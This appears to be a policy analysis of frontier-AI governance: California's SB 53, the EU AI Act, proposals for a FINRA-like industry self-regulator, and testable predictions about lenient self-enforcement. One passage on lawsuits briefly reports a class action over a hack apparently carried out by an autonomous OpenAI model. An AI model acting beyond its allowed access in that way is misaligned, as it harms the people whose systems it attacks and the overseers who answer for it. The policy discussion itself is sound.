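California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The state can therefore enforce a company's promises about its own conduct, although the company still writes them.

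A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the developer to publish any material change with a justification. Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear reasons when they loosened their frameworks in 2025. They would now have to explain such changes publicly, though the explanation wouldn't have to be convincing.

The EU's AI Act relies less on the companies' own wording. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

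The maximum EU fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $1 million, or 0.002% of its revenue, for a single violation in California. A developer might reasonably treat the Californian fine as an expense and worry more about the publicity.

As of early December 2026, the authorities seem to have announced no fines under either law, so the size of the penalties is little guide yet to how they will be used. OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex would be a natural case for California, but the framework's ambiguous wording would make it difficult.

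Private lawsuits may move faster. Duball describes a class action in California against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs rely on a state law against computer fraud and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the harm from AI requires strong legal liability as well as regulation. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if no one inspects it. But a court can award damages only after harm has occurred, and a bad enough accident could cost more than the company is worth.

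Congress could also override SB 53. It has tried to override state AI laws before, and if it succeeded without passing a federal replacement, the main domestic law that holds American developers to their frameworks would no longer apply.

### Who should be in charge

Hassabis argues for an industry-funded body mainly because testing frontier models takes scarce engineers and large amounts of computing power, and he thinks most of the money will have to come from industry. Thomas adds that Congress doesn't let federal agencies pay $1 million salaries but has repeatedly created SROs that can.

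An obvious objection is that the companies would be paying their own examiner. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. As a compromise, it proposes that industry could pay for shared testing equipment, while only neutral funders would pay the people who decide what counts as safe. This is sensible if neutral funders can be found, and it protects the decisions where a small concession to the industry would do the most damage.

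Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a stronger public regulator, even though his company is helping to set up the private one. A company that wants a law may still think a private body is better than nothing in the meantime. On 12 September Amodei also called for slower AI development, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. A public regulator could impose a slower pace on developers that disagreed, which a voluntary body cannot do. But governments may take the private body's existence as a reason to delay regulation further.

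Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His complaint has a sound basis, since a rule that requires months of expensive testing costs a small company proportionally more than Google. But Cohere also has its own interest in opposing such rules, because its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so it might have more to change than its competitors.

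Thomas answers this kind of objection by proposing to bind only developers with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold few models have reached. Members would elect the industry's representatives on the board, instead of each large firm getting a seat. The government supervisor would set the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. A company below the threshold would not be bound by the rules but would have no vote on them, even if it expected to reach the threshold within a year.

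Another of Thomas's safeguards would require new independent governors to win majority support from both the sitting independents and the industry governors. Thomas wants candidates whom the industry will respect, but the rule would also let industry governors block anyone they expected to be strict.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has attacked the warnings behind these plans more than the plans themselves. The Straits Times quotes him calling predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" and saying they had no scientific basis. If he is right, expensive testing before release would delay useful products for little benefit. Yet Nvidia signed the accord. Meta signed too, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was only "a start". Neither company is one of the Standards Authority's three founders. If both stayed out, the authority would have no power over Meta's models or over Nvidia,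 the main supplier of AI chips.

### Antitrust and constitutional limits

Competition law limits what a purely private body can do. Competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they sell, so an agreement by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their models could look like a violation. Denying a rival a certificate that its customers expect could look like one too. Shared test methods and incident reports are much safer legally, but less useful against a developer determined to release a dangerous model. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore push the authority towards lenient rules even if its founders meant well.

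Thomas proposes that Congress create an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. Until then, the president could give an early version of the body some protection under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies. Government agencies could also refuse to buy models that didn't meet the body's standards. That would give developers a financial reason to comply, though a weaker one for those that sell little to the government.

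Under the Constitution, Congress may not give a private organisation coercive authority unless a public agency keeps the final say. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court made a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so a court would probably want at least as much government review.

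Cato argues that a private regulator would exercise public power with too little accountability unless the government supervised it closely, and that close supervision would bring back the appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Securities regulation moved toward close supervision. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William Douglas, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it, but Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges in 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short.

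Cato would split the work among several smaller bodies, each under an agency with expertise in the subject. One might test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. Private experts would do the testing, and the agency would either issue any order to suspend a model itself or review the case before the order took effect. This would reduce the power of any single body, but a general-purpose model would need approval from several. A developer might also steer its model towards the most lenient body, which Cato wants to limit by setting a common federal minimum.

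Thomas's single body would face a similar constitutional test. To try to pass it, he would let the supervisor approve every rule, hear appeals and enforce the rules itself. He concedes that this could give a politically motivated supervisor too much influence. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* added to that concern, because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on the SRO's board for independence and would allow only the board to remove its members.

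The Standards Authority would avoid most of the constitutional problems because it would have no legal power over anyone, but it would still face the full antitrust problem. A statute could deal with both, but Duball reports that Congress is deadlocked over AI legislation and that Trump opposes it.

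## What the evidence predicts for AI, and how to test it

Gavoor expects industry self-regulation to become one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term, because federal policy shifts with each president and the states are producing a patchwork of rules. If that's right, the record of other self-regulating industries can help predict how strictly AI companies will enforce their own rules, to the extent that AI resembles those industries.

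### Where AI resembles the other industries

Outsiders can read a developer's safety framework, but they can't see its tests or the models it uses only internally. Better monitoring tools may not change this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI models in use. Companies already run the underlying technology for 15 of them, but those ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates, so an auditor would still depend heavily on the firm under audit.

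Delay is also expensive. If a new model would bring in $20 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost up to $600 million, 600 times the largest penalty California can impose for one violation of a safety framework. Some customers would wait, but others would switch to a rival and stay there.

The planned Standards Authority would probably rely on its founders for money, and perhaps also for access to the models it tests.

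### Where AI differs

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this makes the industry fairly easy for the law to observe, even without a much larger government. An enforcer with six firms to watch can't claim, as the ASA might, that there are too many violators to pursue. But each firm also has far more leverage over a body it helps fund. Having so few firms therefore favours strict enforcement by a government but lenient enforcement by an industry body.

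Competition between developers could make an industry body stricter. Thomas points out that each rule burdens some developers more than others, so some firm will always gain when the body enforces it. Competitors bring most of the cases before the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body. But developers may be reluctant to help delay a rival's model, since their own could be delayed next.

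Suppose a delay costs the offender $600 million and earns each of its two rivals $150 million. If the body catches all three developers once, each loses $600 million from its own delay and gains $300 million from its rivals' delays, for a net loss of $300 million. All three would be better off overlooking each other's violations. A developer would prefer strict enforcement only if it expected the body to catch it less than half as often as each of its rivals.

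A serious AI accident could hurt every developer, as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear utility. This shared risk is the best reason to expect AI companies to police each other more strictly than stockbrokers did. But nuclear utilities faced little competition. An AI developer that expects a careless rival to cause the accident anyway has less reason to hold back. Shared risk also gives developers a reason to keep each other's failures quiet.

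Many AI safety thresholds have no agreed measure, which makes lenient enforcement easier. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Training computation can be expressed as a number, but even that is a disputed guide to risk. Ansari notes that a capability normally requiring 10²⁶ operations to train might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation when it is used. Such a model would fall well below the membership threshold in Thomas's proposal. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, which avoids part of this problem, but someone would still have to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough.

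### The argument over copying finance

Supporters of a FINRA for AI mostly argue that government is too slow and lacks the expertise. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that AI moves much faster than federal rulemaking, although the Examiner had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reprints an abstract in which the law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging developers' safeguards. Both may be right, but expertise doesn't make an enforcer willing to punish the firms that fund it, since the NASD understood Nasdaq very well and still did nothing about the pricing convention.

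Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the progressive Roosevelt Institute, draws the opposite lesson from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), he accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He wants policymakers to avoid locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. The NASD's history supports that worry, since a committee drawn largely from market-making firms obstructed small-order firms that wanted to join. But Gadinis's findings about the SEC suggest that a public agency might favour large firms too.

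The institute's president, Wilkins (2026), goes further in *Fear Itself*, rejecting industry self-regulation and calling for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. That would reduce the industry's control, but public representatives would still need access to the evidence.

A 2026 post on Oxford Law Blogs, whose author also wrote an OECD working paper, argues that governments confronting large technology companies face the same difficulties that financial regulators often failed to overcome before 2008. If governments continue to "regulate, then hesitate", as the post describes, the threat of government action may be too weak to keep an industry body strict.

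Others doubt that old institutions suit AI at all. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) criticises the government for habitually stretching laws written for other industries to cover new technology, and calls for a new expert agency. Ball would instead have the government authorise several competing private bodies to oversee developers. Developers that opted in would get protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but these would have to be strong, because developers could choose a lenient overseer, just as Gujarat's factories could choose a lenient auditor.

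The finance comparison is better suited to predicting how a body that depends on its members will behave than to deciding who should regulate AI. Most of this argument is about that broader question.

### Five predictions

The predictions assume that AI companies, or a body they fund, do most of the enforcing, and that no public authority can see how much they really enforce. Strong government supervision would make most of the predictions less likely to come true. The percentages are rough judgements, since nobody has enough comparable cases to calculate them.

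#### Disclosure rules before delays

Before an industry body delays a member's release against that member's wishes, it will penalise a member for failing to publish something. Responsible Care required procedures but set no limits on pollution, and a federal agency, not INPO, shut the Peach Bottom plant.

The probability is about 80%, because a missing report is easy to prove and cheap to fix, while a delay can be very expensive. It isn't higher because Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public without being ordered to by anyone outside the company, which suggests that developers sometimes accept large costs.

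The prediction would fail if the body held back a founder's major model for a month before it had penalised anyone over disclosure. If the body never penalised anyone, the prediction would remain untested. Even a correct prediction wouldn't prove selective enforcement, since an honest enforcer might also start with the easiest cases. A fairer test would compare breaches of both kinds that the body could prove equally well.

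#### Outsiders and small developers before founders

For breaches of similar seriousness, the self-regulatory body will sanction later members and small developers before it sanctions Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The main evidence for this is the NASD's repeated sweeps of small-order firms and Meta's tolerance of hundreds of strikes against its most valuable advertisers. The body can't fine a company that never joins, but it could deny that company a certificate that customers expect.

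This prediction has only about a 60% chance of being right. A scandal at a founding company would do the most damage to the body's credibility, and the evidence on whether FINRA favours large firms is inconclusive. The founding companies also build many of the most capable models, so they may commit more of the breaches that nobody can ignore.

A substantial penalty for a founder would count against the prediction if smaller members had escaped punishment for similar breaches. A few cases can't settle whether the prediction is right, though. Even if founders and other members committed equal numbers of similar breaches and the body treated them alike, four sanctions would all fall on the other members one time in sixteen. Penalties under California or EU law wouldn't count either way, because public authorities enforce those laws, which mainly target large developers.

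#### A rise after a scare, then a decline

Enforcement will increase after a serious incident or a credible threat of legislation, then weaken once the pressure eases. The NASD brought many more cases over quotes and trade reports after the SEC opened its inquiry, and Meta disbanded its Chinese anti-scam team after the team had halved the problem.

AI companies' plans already fit the first half of this pattern, though announcing a standards body is much easier than enforcing a rule. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI, amid rising fears about AI, confirmed it was working on such a body. A week later, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan.

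Enforcement is about 85% likely to rise after a scare, because fear of new laws and fear for the industry's reputation would each cause it to. It is only about 60% likely to decline later. AI incidents may be so frequent that the pressure never eases, and Lawfare reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. Congress can also make stricter supervision permanent, as it did for the stock exchanges in 1975.

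Thomas warns that an SRO under no pressure would serve its own interests best by writing one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stopping. He would let a government supervisor demand a new rule by a fixed date and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. The federal energy regulator can demand a standard from the electricity industry's SRO but can't impose consequences if the response is poor. A permanent power like the one Thomas proposes would make a decline less likely.

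The government's AI task force is due to finish its 120-day review in February 2027, which may provide an early test. If it recommends no new law, researchers could track enforcement over the following two years. They should measure effort, such as hours of testing per release, instead of counting sanctions. The prediction that enforcement will decline would be wrong if effort stayed near its peak for those two years with no new incident or legislative threat.

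#### Rewriting costly rules instead of breaking them

When a safety rule would delay a release or make a developer lose an important contract, the developer will loosen the rule more often than it openly breaks it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all loosened parts of their frameworks, while the clearest admitted breaches are small.

This is the most likely of the five predictions, at about 90%. California's law strengthens the incentive to rewrite rules, because it punishes breaches but allows revisions. A shared rulebook would be harder to rewrite because other members would have to agree, but they may want looser rules too. Developers could also read a rule narrowly instead of rewriting it, as critics say OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

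Simply counting known revisions and breaches would make the prediction look right even if it were wrong, because companies publish their revisions and can hide their breaches. Auditors would need to check each release against the rules in force when the developer began testing the model. The prediction would fail if, over two years, they confirmed more deliberate breaches of costly rules than there were revisions loosening such rules.

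Some revisions will be sensible corrections, and timing may help to distinguish them from the others. A developer with three well-spaced major releases a year spends 180 days, about half the year, in the 60 days before a release. If releases didn't influence its revisions, about half of its loosened rules should fall in those periods. A much larger share would suggest that the developer was loosening rules so that it could release its products.

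#### Fewer failures from auditors the developer chooses

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays will report fewer failures than an auditor assigned at random to examine the same evidence. The most direct support comes from the Gujarat experiment, where auditors reported far more honestly after researchers changed how factories' auditors were selected and paid.

Some commercial auditors see a similar danger. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that without rules for auditors, careless firms will undercut careful ones. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. Both writers work for firms that stand to gain if the government requires accredited audits, so their warnings are weaker evidence than the experiment.

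The probability is about 75%. Pensamiento and Valdés's laboratory results support the same conclusion as those from Gujarat, but AI audits will depend much more on judgement, and an assigned auditor may miss the same problems as a chosen one. The first auditors may also be unusually careful because so many people will be watching them.

To test the prediction, someone would have to assign second auditors, which the six companies' commitments don't require. Suppose the companies' own auditors examine 300 safety controls and an assigned auditor re-examines a random 60. If the companies' auditors fail 6 of those 60 and the assigned auditor fails 18, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. If the assigned auditor fails only 9, the difference could easily be chance. If a test large enough to detect a moderate difference found none, that would count against the prediction.

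### What companies would have to publish

Researchers can already compare old and new versions of safety frameworks. For the rest, they would need records that nobody has yet promised to release:

| Record | What it should include | What it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected breaches | The developer, the rule, the seriousness, the strength of the evidence and the outcome | Leniency over delays and towards founders |
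| Enforcement effort | Staff hours, tests and releases examined each quarter | Whether enforcement fades |
| Rule changes | Exact wording, dates, reasons and the dates of nearby releases | Whether developers rewrite costly rules |
| Paired audits | Both auditors' findings, and who chose and paid each auditor | Whether chosen auditors are more lenient |
| Random checks | How many controls the checkers examined and how many failed | The violation rate |

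The record of breaches must include cases that the body dropped or settled informally. Thomas wants an AI self-regulator to resolve most disputes by fixing the problem and to issue formal judgments only rarely. That may be the quickest way to make a model safe. But if the body published only its formal judgments, a founder with many informal settlements would appear to have a clean record.

Random checks matter most, because they can reveal breaches that the enforcer never looked for. The Cato Institute suggests that evaluators could audit each other's work and publish measures of their performance, which would help show which evaluators were too lenient. Security-cleared researchers could inspect details too dangerous to publish. Removing companies' names wouldn't protect them much, since readers could easily guess which of six developers had released a model in a given week.

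The body should also publish who funds it. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter mainly about climate standards, asks standards bodies to disclose the source, amount and conditions of their funding. It would also bar industry from choosing non-industry representatives, whereas Thomas would let industry governors vote on them. The Standards Authority's founders could agree to such rules most easily before it opens, while none of them has a disciplinary record to protect.
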